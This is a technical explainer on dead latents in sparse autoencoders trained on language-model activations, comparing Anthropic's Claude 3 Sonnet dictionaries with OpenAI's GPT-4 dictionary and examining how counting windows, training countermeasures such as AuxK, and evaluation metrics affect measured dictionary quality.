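# Prevalence of dead latents in large sparse autoencoders and their effect on dictionary quality

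## What dead latents are and how they are counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a latent (Anthropic's papers say "feature"), a unit of the SAE tied to one direction in the larger network's activation space. During training, many latents stop responding to any input, and researchers call these dead latents. In some very large SAEs they are the majority. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that 65% of latents were dead in the largest SAE trained for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. A dead latent uses memory and computing time but represents nothing. The amount of waste is hard to measure, partly because researchers judge whether a latent is dead from a finite sample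 of text, and partly because several common quality scores leave dead latents out.

### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual entries, or neurons, are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), for example, describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions partly overlap. SAEs are meant to recover those directions.

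It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each latent, the pre-activation. A nonlinear function then sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each number that remains by the direction of its latent and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E holds the encoder's weights, the columns of D are the directions, and b and c are biases, that is, learned offsets. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss

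‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the activations, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets its strength. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a different design, the TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latent activations on each token. It needs no L1 penalty, so its main loss is just the reconstruction error.

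The dictionary is the full set of directions, and its size n counts every latent, including dead ones. Researchers want n to be large because models represent many rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary tends to have a latent for a concept only if the concept is common enough in the training text, and that larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts. They estimated that representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, meaning latents that fired at least once in the sample used for counting. The estimate counts only alive latents, so a dictionary in which most latents are dead represents far fewer rare concepts than its size suggests.

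### Why a silent latent tends to stay silent

A sparse code sets nearly all latents to zero on any given token, so a latent becomes a problem only when it is zero on every token. Training uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, to adjust the weights in the direction that lowers it. Latent i contributes zᵢ times its direction to the reconstruction, so when zᵢ is zero, changing the direction has no effect and the direction gets no gradient. The encoder weights get none either, because ReLU outputs zero for any negative pre-activation, and a small change to the weights leaves it negative. A latent therefore gets a gradient from the main loss only on tokens where it fires, and one that never fires gets none.

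Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two ways a latent can be dead. In any SAE with a ReLU, a latent is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every input. In a TopK SAE, a latent can have positive pre-activations and still be dead because it never ranks among the k largest. A dead latent can revive in either case, but only through changes to other parameters. A change in the shared bias b can raise a negative pre-activation above zero, and the activations of alive latents can shrink until the dead latent enters the top k.

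Researchers also try to revive dead latents directly. Bricken and colleagues used a method called resampling, in which they reset the weights of dead latents at four points in training, moving them towards inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. AuxK, an extra loss term, trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

### Counting silence in a finite sample

The usual definition comes from Templeton and colleagues, who counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues adopted the same figure. This cutoff is a convention, and it can count a latent as dead when it only fires rarely. If a latent fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it does not fire over T tokens is (1 − p)^T, which is about e^(−pT) for small p.

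| Firing rate p | Silent over 100,000 tokens | Silent over 10 million | Silent over 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 37% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 0.005% | about 0% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires once in a million tokens is almost certain to fire at least once. One that fires once in 10 million has better than a one-in-three chance of looking dead, and one that fires once in 100 million will nearly always look dead. A count of dead latents therefore includes some ultra-rare ones, which fire so seldom that a finite sample may miss them or contain too few examples to judge them.

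The table has other columns because not everyone uses 10 million examples. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million. Simon and colleagues used 100,000 held-out examples, and a window of 256,000 during training. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, counts latents that never fire across its evaluation set. A shorter window can only raise the dead share, by an amount that depends on how many latents fire often enough to appear in the longer window but too rarely to appear in the shorter one. In Simon and colleagues' SAEs, the dead share levelled off by about 100,000 examples. This suggests that 100,000 is enough for dictionaries of around 8,000 latents, the size they mostly trained. It is less certain to be enough for dictionaries of millions, since Gao and colleagues found that the typical firing rate falls as the dictionary grows.

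Assuming that firings are independent also understates the chance of silence, because many latents fire in bunches. Bricken and colleagues show a latent for Arabic script that was active on every token of a short passage, and another for DNA that keeps firing as a sequence continues. If a latent fires in runs of b tokens, and the runs arrive independently, there are about pT/b chances to catch it instead of pT, and the probability of silence rises to roughly e^(−pT/b). At a rate of one in a million, runs of five tokens raise the chance of silence over 10 million tokens from 0.005% to about 14%. In the extreme case, where text is cut into passages of 64 tokens, the length that Gao and colleagues used, and a latent fires on every token of the few passages that trigger it, the chance is about 86%.

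Shuffling has the opposite effect. Bricken and colleagues drew 250 tokens from each passage and mixed many passages together before training, which scatters a run across the data and brings the count closer to the simple formula. Ten million tokens of continuous text are therefore a weaker test for dead latents than ten million shuffled tokens.

### The low-frequency cluster of 2023

Mixing ultra-rare latents in with dead ones matters only if the ultra-rare ones represent something. The first substantial evidence suggested that they mostly do not. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 latents and came from a one-layer language model. Of these latents, 168 (4%) fired on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 (7%) fired on fewer than one in a million and had other unusual properties. The researchers excluded both groups from their interpretability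 analysis, so their scores cover only the remaining 3,636.

In a second dictionary, they plotted firing rates on a logarithmic scale and found two clusters, one around 10⁻⁵ and one around 10⁻⁷. On informal inspection, almost all latents in the upper cluster were interpretable and almost none in the lower one were. They concluded that the lower cluster appeared to be an artifact of SAE training and not a property of the language model. Longer training made more of these latents completely dead, and the paper calls such neurons "de facto dead", although a count of dead latents misses them. The count can therefore include some latents that fire rarely but may be useful, and omit others that fire occasionally but serve no purpose.

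A replication by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, which Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, is a clear example of the second error. Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the dictionary was in an ultra-low-frequency cluster, defined more loosely as latents that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these latents had encoder weights pointing in the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret. On one input, 95% of the cluster fired together. Latents that fire together also make a dead count unstable, because a single unusual input can change whether a large group is counted as dead.

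Gao and colleagues looked for the second hump in their own SAEs and did not see one; the logarithms of the firing rates formed roughly a bell curve. Their method weakens this evidence against the cluster, because training applied AuxK to any latent that had been silent for 10 million tokens, which sets a soft floor on firing rates near 10⁻⁷. They also measured the rates on 15 million tokens, too few to resolve rates much lower than that.

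The 2023 finding that a cluster of rarely firing latents was uninterpretable may not apply to very large dictionaries. If Templeton and colleagues are right about how rare a concept a dictionary can capture, one with 10 million alive latents should have some for concepts that occur about once in 10 million tokens. The uninterpretable latents in the 2023 cluster fired at the same rate, so firing rate alone cannot be used to distinguish the two kinds. Bricken and colleagues could separate their clusters more cleanly by also using each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder weights, which can be computed without observing more firings.

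### What the usual scores do with a dead latent

Papers report two numbers for almost every SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Normalized MSE is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Deleting every dead latent from a dictionary would change neither number on the sample where those latents never fired. The damage appears only in comparison with a dictionary of the same size and L0 that has kept more latents alive and reconstructs better. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used evaluation suite, treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, for the broader reason that small gains on it need not yield more useful latents.

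Automated interpretability scores address usefulness more directly. In the standard procedure, as described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the evaluator picks latents at random, a language model writes a description of each, and a second model uses the description to predict where the latent fires. The description is based on examples of the latent firing. A dead latent has no such examples, so the evaluator must either leave it out or assign it a score by convention.

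Whether the denominator is alive latents or all latents can affect the result more than anything else. For example, a hypothetical dictionary of 32,768 latents, 70% of them dead, has about 9,830 alive latents. If 60% of those, about 5,898, are interpretable, the dictionary is 60% interpretable as a share of alive latents and 18% as a share of all latents. A second hypothetical dictionary of the same size has 10% dead latents, and half of its alive ones, about 14,750, are interpretable. It scores lower than the first as a share of alive latents (50% against 60%) but much higher as a share of all latents (45% against 18%). Measurement noise is small by comparison. When Chanin ran the automated score five times on one SAE, the results had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004.

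Both percentages are valid. The percentage of alive latents describes what a user can expect from a working latent picked at random, while the percentage of all latents describes what the builder got for the size of the dictionary. Readers need both the denominator and the share of dead latents to interpret a score either way.

Ultra-rare latents also tend to go unscored. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how *SAEBench* scores a latent. The method collects twelve non-overlapping windows of text around the latent's strongest activations, seven around weaker ones, and ten random windows for contrast. It uses fifteen of the activating windows to write the description and holds back four for the test. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, with no clustering, would need about 120 million tokens to fill the first twelve windows. With fewer examples,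 an evaluator has little text for writing the description or testing it, and so has good reason to set a minimum and skip latents below it.

In the invented dictionary, suppose 2,000 of the 9,830 alive latents fall below that minimum and the 60% applies only to the other 7,830. The known interpretable latents then number about 4,700, or 14% of the dictionary, though the true share could be as high as 20%. Skipping the 2,000 inflates the score if they resemble the 2023 cluster, but if they represent rare concepts, it leaves out what a large dictionary is meant to capture.

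Concept coverage avoids the denominator problem by counting concepts instead of latents. The evaluator fixes a list of concepts and measures the share that have a matching latent in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt naming each concept, generated explanations for the five most active latents, and had a person judge whether any of them singled out the concept. Simon and colleagues used a list of 187 concepts from protein biology and required a latent to predict the concept with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.7. A dead latent matches no concept, so it cannot raise coverage, and each listed concept without a matching latent lowers it. Coverage still depends on the list, because a dictionary with mostly dead latents can cover nearly all of a list of common concepts if the dead latents would have represented rarer ones.

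## Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents

The 65% figure comes from the largest of three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model at the time. All three took their input from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Training on the residual stream takes less compute than training on the wider layers of neurons, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. The SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty.

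| Dictionary size n | Dead share | Dead latents | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 0.02 million | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 1.47 million | 2.73 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 21.8 million | 11.7 million |

The usual scores give little sign of this. All three SAEs had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which means a normalized MSE of 0.35 or less. (That this figure matches the largest dead share is a coincidence.)

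### How the alive count grew with size

Quadrupling the dictionary from 1 to 4 million latents multiplied the alive ones by 2.7. The next step, to eight times the size, multiplied them by 4.3. Both steps fit the same curve:

alive latents ≈ constant × n^0.70

The largest dictionary had 29.4 million more latents than the middle one and about 9 million more alive latents, which is 31% of the increase. Between the smallest and middle dictionaries, the gain in alive latents was 54% of the increase.

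The exponent is calculated from three rounded percentages, and Templeton and colleagues do not propose it as a law. Rounding alone allows anything from 0.69 to 0.71 for each step. The curve also fails below about 980,000 latents, where it predicts more alive latents than the dictionary contains. Dictionary size was not the only thing that varied, because the researchers also tuned the learning rate. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million latents and 7% of them dead, is far from the curve, so the exponent describes at most one training recipe.

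Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) had described that recipe a month earlier and reported that less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, again over 10 million samples. With so few dead, the team used neither resampling nor ghost grads, which give dead latents an artificial gradient, and it had seen no improvement in loss from either. It also reported reaching dictionaries of "single digit millions without issues". That is hard to reconcile with 35% dead at 4 million, unless "issues" refers to the loss, which kept falling as dictionaries grew. All results shown in the note come from dictionaries of 131,072 latents on models with one or four layers, so the 1% may describe much smaller SAEs than those trained on Sonnet.

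In the same note, the team reported that reconstruction error at the start of training rose with dictionary size, and thought this might cause problems in sufficiently large dictionaries. Whether this higher initial error caused the dead latents in the Sonnet SAEs is unknown.

### What the dead latents cost

For a fixed input width, the compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues varied both to find the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power of compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these results to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run.

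The researchers chose the number of latents and training steps to minimize loss, which reflects dead latents only indirectly. They call loss a useful proxy and say that dictionaries with low loss tend to have fewer dead latents. Across the three Sonnet SAEs, however, larger dictionaries had lower losses but a higher share of dead latents. By this standard, a run with two thirds of its latents dead can still make the best use of its budget if the remaining third lowers the loss more than a different split between latents and steps would have. The analysis does not show how much lower the loss would have been with more latents alive.

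A dead latent takes as much compute to train as a live one unless the software skips it. Much of the work can be skipped, because only the encoder's forward pass has to process every latent. In *Circuit Tracing*, a later Anthropic paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe such skipping as an optimization they had not implemented. If the compute for the 34-million run was spread evenly over its latents, 65% of it went to latents that ended up dead. An SAE with 11.7 million latents, trained for the same number of steps, would have needed about a third of the compute, but nobody knew in advance how to train one in which every latent survived.

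The true share of wasted compute is probably lower. Some compute goes to running Sonnet to collect the activations, and that amount does not depend on the size of the dictionary. Some of the latents counted as dead may fire very rarely. Latents that died partway through training also contributed until then. If the dead latents were active, on average, for the first fifth of the run, the wasted share would be 52%.

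Latents that were idle for a long time and then revived would push the figure up, since a count at the end of training misses them. They should be uncommon in this design. The encoder in Anthropic's April note is applied directly to the activation vector, without first subtracting a shared bias, so each latent's pre-activation for a given input depends only on its own weights and bias. Changes elsewhere in the SAE therefore cannot revive a latent that has stopped firing. Only leftover optimizer momentum or a new token that happens to activate it can do so.

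### Which concepts got a latent

To measure what the larger dictionaries gained, Templeton and colleagues also took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked whether each SAE had a matching latent. They chose names that ranged from common to very rare, favouring single words with few other meanings. They estimated how common each concept was by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the SAE's training data.

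The researchers found how frequent a concept must be for a dictionary to be more than 50% likely to include it. For each of the three SAEs, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the largest SAE, that is slightly less than one mention per 11.7 million tokens.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" then rescaled the concept frequencies for each SAE by its number of alive latents, and the three curves roughly overlapped. This is the best evidence that the alive count is the right measure of a dictionary's size. If total size determined how rare a concept a dictionary could capture, the largest dictionary should capture concepts 32 times rarer than the smallest does, whereas the alive counts predict a factor of 11. Rescaling by total size would therefore leave those two dictionaries' curves out of line by a factor of almost three, which should be visible. The result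 does not establish the relation precisely, because there are only three dictionaries and the match was judged by eye.

The researchers speculate that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary's N alive latents cover roughly the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts will have a frequency proportional to 1/N, regardless of how many latents are dead.

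A dictionary would need a billion alive latents to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. If the relation's exponent of 0.70 held at that scale, which is far outside the measured range, the dictionary would need about 19 billion latents in total, and about 95% of them would be dead.

The 34-million SAE seems to have missed some of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, even though 21.8 million of its latents were dead. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues likewise write in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later note from Anthropic, that the company's largest SAEs are "nowhere close to exhausting" what the model can represent.

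A reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The dictionary would still lack a single latent for the city that a researcher could look up, or turn up and down to test its effect.

The number of alive latents can overstate the number of distinct concepts, because larger dictionaries also divide old concepts more finely. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other latents cover new concepts, such as a group about earthquakes in the two larger SAEs that has no nearby counterpart in the smallest. The 11.7 million alive latents are therefore an upper limit on the number of distinct concepts, and a much tighter one than the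 full 33.6 million.

### Are all the dead latents dead?

The threshold result can also be used to check the dead count. A concept mentioned once in 11.7 million tokens appears 0.85 times, on average, in a sample of 10 million. If a latent fires once for each mention and at no other time, the formula for the probability of silence gives it a 43% chance of being counted as dead, even though it works as intended.

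| Dictionary size n | Concept frequency at one over the alive count | Expected mentions in 10 million tokens | Chance of no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1 in 1.03 million | 9.7 | 0.006% |
| 4,194,304 | 1 in 2.73 million | 3.7 | 2.6% |
| 33,554,432 | 1 in 11.7 million | 0.85 | 43% |

The 10-million-token window is therefore more than long enough for the smallest dictionary but barely long enough for the largest. The 2% and 35% figures probably include few latents of this kind, but the 65% figure may include many, which would represent the rarest concepts.

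The published figures don't show how many of the latents counted as dead are really ultra-rare. If one in ten of those in the largest SAE were, the dead share would fall only from 65% to 58.5%, but the number of alive latents would rise by 19%, to 13.9 million. The exponent for the last step would rise from 0.70 to 0.78, so the close agreement between the two steps may partly result from the counting window. A count over 100 million tokens would mostly settle the question, because a concept at the same threshold would then be mentioned about 8.5 times and would almost never be missed.

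The thresholds fall slightly below one over the alive count, but this does not by itself indicate that the window missed alive latents. An undercount would produce that pattern in the largest SAE, but the smallest SAE shows it too, and the window can have missed very few alive latents there.

All of these estimates treat the frequency of a concept's name as the firing rate of its latent, but a latent can fire more or less often than the name appears. Many fire more often because they respond to more than the name. Latents for countries often fire where a text describes the country without naming it, and the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to the bridge in several languages and, weakly, to other landmarks nearby. The extra firings make these latents easier to detect, although repeated firings within a single run of continuous text add almost nothing to the chance of detection.

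Other latents fire less often than the name appears, because the researchers accepted latents that covered only a subset of a concept, and these would not fire on many mentions. The search for names also makes errors, counting every use of "lead", even when the text isn't about the metal, and missing names followed directly by a comma or full stop. The 43% is best read as a sign that the window is too short for this dictionary, not as an estimate of how many latents the window misclassified.

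### What the interpretability test sampled

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons. The latents scored significantly higher on the standard automated test, which used Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, as the evaluator. They also scored higher when Opus rated how well each description fitted the text that triggered the latent or neuron.

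The researchers do not say whether the sample for these tests could include dead latents. This matters little if they sampled from the smallest SAE, which they used for a neighbouring test of whether latents duplicate neurons. A random draw of 100 latents from that SAE would include about two dead ones, while a draw from the largest would include about 65, which would have no activating text to explain. The result supports the claim that working latents are more interpretable than neurons, but it cannot be multiplied by 34 million to estimate how many interpretable latents the largest SAE contains.

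### Later dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead latents, and within a year Anthropic had changed its procedure with that aim. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) describes two measures, one of which is an extra loss term that applies a small penalty to latents that do not fire. Unlike the 2024 design, this term provides a gradient on every token where a latent is inactive, and the team found it "extremely helpful in reducing dead features".

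The other measure changes the initial encoder biases, which the 2024 recipe set to zero. The new recipe uses some of the data to set each bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/n of inputs, where n is the number of latents. This makes about 10,000 latents active on each input at the start of training. In a dictionary of 33.6 million, each latent would begin by firing on about one token in 3,400. The new recipe also raises the penalty for activity gradually over the whole of training, whereas the older one brought it to full strength in the first 5% of steps. The team does not link this slower schedule to dead latents, and it had not tested every choice separately, so the contribution of each change is unclear.

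The update does not report the share of dead latents, and later Anthropic publications add little. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders of up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using about 16 billion tokens for the largest. These dictionaries are related to SAEs but predict the outputs of a model's neuron layers instead of reconstructing their own input. The implementation notes give the number of tokens, the sparsity target and the starting weights, but not the share of latents that died. Anthropic was still using SAEs in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but that publication does not report the share either. Outside researchers therefore cannot tell from these publications how far the new recipe reduced it from 65%.

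## OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4

A few weeks after Anthropic described its Claude dictionaries, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an SAE with about 16.8 million latents for GPT-4. After training on 40 billion tokens, only 7% of its latents were dead. They also found that without their countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, one of the highest shares on record.

Both figures use the 10-million-token window, but the 90% comes from a 2-million-latent TopK SAE with k = 32, trained on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model than GPT-4. The paper does not report a run of the GPT-4 dictionary without countermeasures, so the two figures do not show how much the countermeasures reduced dead latents in that dictionary.

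### Why fewer latents died

Two measures account for most of the reduction in dead latents. The first was to initialize each latent's encoder weights to point the same way as its randomly drawn decoder direction, so that the latent initially detected the direction it wrote. Training could then move the two apart. The paper does not explain why this keeps latents alive. A likely reason is that a latent that fires early in training adds back something the input contains, so the first gradients are less likely to stop it from firing.

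The other measure is AuxK. Training flags a latent as dead once it has been silent for about 10 million tokens, which is 76 steps at the batch size used in most of the experiments. On each token, AuxK takes the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the error e = x − x̂ that the main reconstruction left. Calling that second reconstruction ê, the full loss is

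‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

The flagged latents receive a gradient again, even when they are outside the top k, and it trains them to reconstruct what the alive latents miss. A latent that improves enough will rank among the k largest on some token and contribute to the main reconstruction again. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses pre-activations that the encoder has already calculated.

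In the GPT-2 test, dead latents spiked early and then generally declined in runs with one or both measures. Gao and colleagues also write that AuxK removes almost all dead latents by the end of training. They did not have enough compute to train the GPT-4 dictionary to convergence, so a longer run might have left fewer than 7% of its latents dead. They found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so a dictionary of 16.8 million latents would need about 23 times as many tokens as one of 131,072.

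A medical search study, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), measured the effect of AuxK separately. Its SAEs had 9,216 latents and took text embeddings from a Gemini model as input. Adding AuxK cut the dead share from 29.4% to 0.4% at k = 64, and from 14.1% to 2.0% at k = 128. Raising k to 256 without AuxK also lowered the share, to 4.1%.

AuxK does not always prevent dead latents. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, but in their worst cases, on other kinds of model, AuxK could not bring the share of dead latents below 75%. In *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents became more common when only about 15 latents were active per input, even with an auxiliary loss, though many of the latents counted as dead did fire, but too rarely to appear in the counting window. Later controlled comparisons suggest that a revived latent may also contribute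 little to the dictionary.

### The comparison with Claude 3 Sonnet

In the GPT-4 dictionary, 7% of latents are dead, which leaves about 15.6 million alive. That is a third more than the 11.7 million alive in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which has twice as many latents in total. In Anthropic's three dictionaries, the number of alive latents grows roughly as n^0.70, where n is the total number of latents. That curve would give about 7.2 million alive latents at the GPT-4 dictionary's size.

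The two runs differed in many ways besides the countermeasures, so the countermeasures may not explain the whole gap between the 65% and 7% figures. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites both figures in a discussion of dead latents and attributes the lower one to a combination of fixes.

| | Anthropic's largest | OpenAI's largest |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Place in the model | Halfway through | Five sixths of the way through |
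| Activation function | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK |
| Input scaling | One factor for all vectors | Each vector scaled to length 1 |
| Centering | None before the encoder | Mean of each vector's entries removed, then a learned bias subtracted |
| Initial encoder directions | Same as decoder | Same as decoder |
| Extra loss for dead latents | None | AuxK |
| Training length | Chosen for lowest loss at a fixed compute budget | 40 billion tokens, short of convergence |

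Both recipes use matched encoder and decoder directions, which Anthropic had described in its April 2024 note. Even with matched directions, 65% of the latents in the Claude dictionary were dead.

The activation function is also a doubtful explanation. Gao and colleagues' baseline ReLU SAEs generally had few dead latents, with a similar or lower share than their TopK SAEs. On GPT-2 small, they reset dead latents four times during training. On GPT-4, they dropped the resets and followed Anthropic's 2024 schedule for the L1 penalty, and the dead shares were still low. These baselines were far smaller than 34 million latents, so ReLU may still produce many dead latents at larger sizes.

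The learning rate could also have contributed. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for minimising error on a fixed compute budget. They also noticed, but did not formally test, that lowering the rate reduced the number of dead latents. Anthropic tuned for low loss on a fixed compute budget, which may have led it to a rate that produced more dead latents.

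The choice of layer can also greatly affect the share of dead latents. In ESM3, a protein model, Simon and colleagues used the same SAE and settings on every layer they tested and found more than 80% of latents dead in early layers but less than 20% in later ones. To separate the causes, researchers would have to use both recipes to train SAEs of the same size on the same activations, and neither company has published such a test.

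### What a dead latent costs at each step

Software can skip most of the work on latents that do not fire, and Gao and colleagues did this with GPU routines called sparse kernels. The exception is the encoder's forward pass, which has to include every latent because a TopK SAE compares all n pre-activations to find the k largest.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" estimates that sparse kernels could in theory reduce compute by up to a factor of six. With the full reduction, a dead latent uses about a sixth of the compute it would in a simple implementation. An alive latent that is inactive on a given token uses the same amount as a dead one, so sparse kernels reduce total compute without changing the share used by dead latents.

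Memory is harder to save. Each latent has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every dimension of the input. The optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, and OpenAI's recipe also keeps a smoothed copy of the weights. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so each latent requires 6,144 stored numbers. If 90% of its latents were dead, a 2-million-latent SAE would store more than 11 billion numbers for them. The pre-activations, one for every latent on every token in a batch, also take up much of the memory.

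AuxK adds 10% to compute, which is worthwhile if it prevents even a fifth of the latents from dying and those latents turn out to be useful.

### How little the reconstruction error changes

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalized MSE of TopK SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations. With natural logarithms, it is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

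The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on k and is the error that remains however many latents there are. At k = 32, the formula simplifies to

L ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

We can use the formula to estimate roughly how much dead latents worsen reconstruction if we assume that a dictionary of 16.8 million latents performs like a smaller one containing only its alive latents.

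| Dead share | Alive latents | Normalized MSE at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 million | 0.299 |
| 7% | 15.6 million | 0.300 |
| 65% | 5.9 million | 0.318 |
| 90% | 1.7 million | 0.344 |

Losing nearly two thirds of the dictionary raises the error by about 6%. Letting 44 latents fire on each token instead of 32 would cancel the increase. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction error could easily miss the lost latents, or attribute the higher error to a slightly different sparsity setting.

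These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on the GPT-4 dictionary. The fit comes from dictionaries with fewer than a million latents, and the 16.8-million-latent run never converged. Treating dead latents as absent may also overestimate the dictionary's quality, since the surviving latents may have trained badly while others were dying. In their GPT-2 test, Gao and colleagues describe the error as "substantially worse" with up to 90% of latents dead.

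Dead latents can also distort the scaling law. If the number of alive latents grows only as n^0.70, as in the Claude dictionaries, and the error depends on alive latents, then a law fitted to total latents has an exponent of 0.163 × 0.70, or about 0.114. Halving the size-dependent part of the error would then take about 440 times as many latents instead of 71. A researcher who did not count dead latents might conclude that few features remain to be found, when the problem is that training leaves many of the added latents dead.

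*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that among TopK SAEs trained with AuxK, the sparser ones took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially in wide dictionaries, and some never revived them all. Dictionary size had no measurable effect on the error of the sparser SAEs, and the paper suggests dead latents as a possible reason.

### When many alive latents share one feature

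Keeping latents alive does not guarantee that they represent different features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied feature manifolds, which are features that vary continuously along a curve or surface. In a toy example, they trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling as dozens of live latents divided the circle, a single feature, into ever narrower arcs.

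Their model treats training as a choice about where to place N latents. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, which leave a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) on that feature. Training minimizes the total

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

If every feature is either present or absent, each needs only one latent, and a dictionary of N latents covers the N most common features. If a feature is a manifold, each extra latent assigned to it may lower the loss further. Suppose the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β), and the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). When α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because another latent on a common manifold lowers the loss more than a first latent on a rare feature.

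In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on that one manifold. Those 97 million latents would not count as dead, and the loss would still follow a smooth power law.

It could also add to the losses from dead latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features grows as the 0.70 power of the number of alive latents. If the number of alive latents also grew as n^0.70, the number of features would grow as about n^0.49, and quadrupling the dictionary would only roughly double the features it found.

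Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions had a β of roughly 0.05, low enough to cause concern. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as real features vary in intensity, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension and gained almost nothing from more. The researchers consider this case more realistic, and it is the best argument that the problem is small in practice.

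They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope, Google's open SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and did not find a large share of latents with nearly identical directions. A few SAEs had between 10 and 100 such latents. In the one they examined, with about 262,000 latents, each such latent's closest neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens. They wonder whether training began to divide up a manifold and then deactivated one latent in each pair to reduce the number of active latents.

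### What the other metrics add

Gao and colleagues tested SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small with several measures besides reconstruction, because an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every input perfectly with one latent per token and reveal no structure. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these measures, except when k came close to the width of the model's activations.

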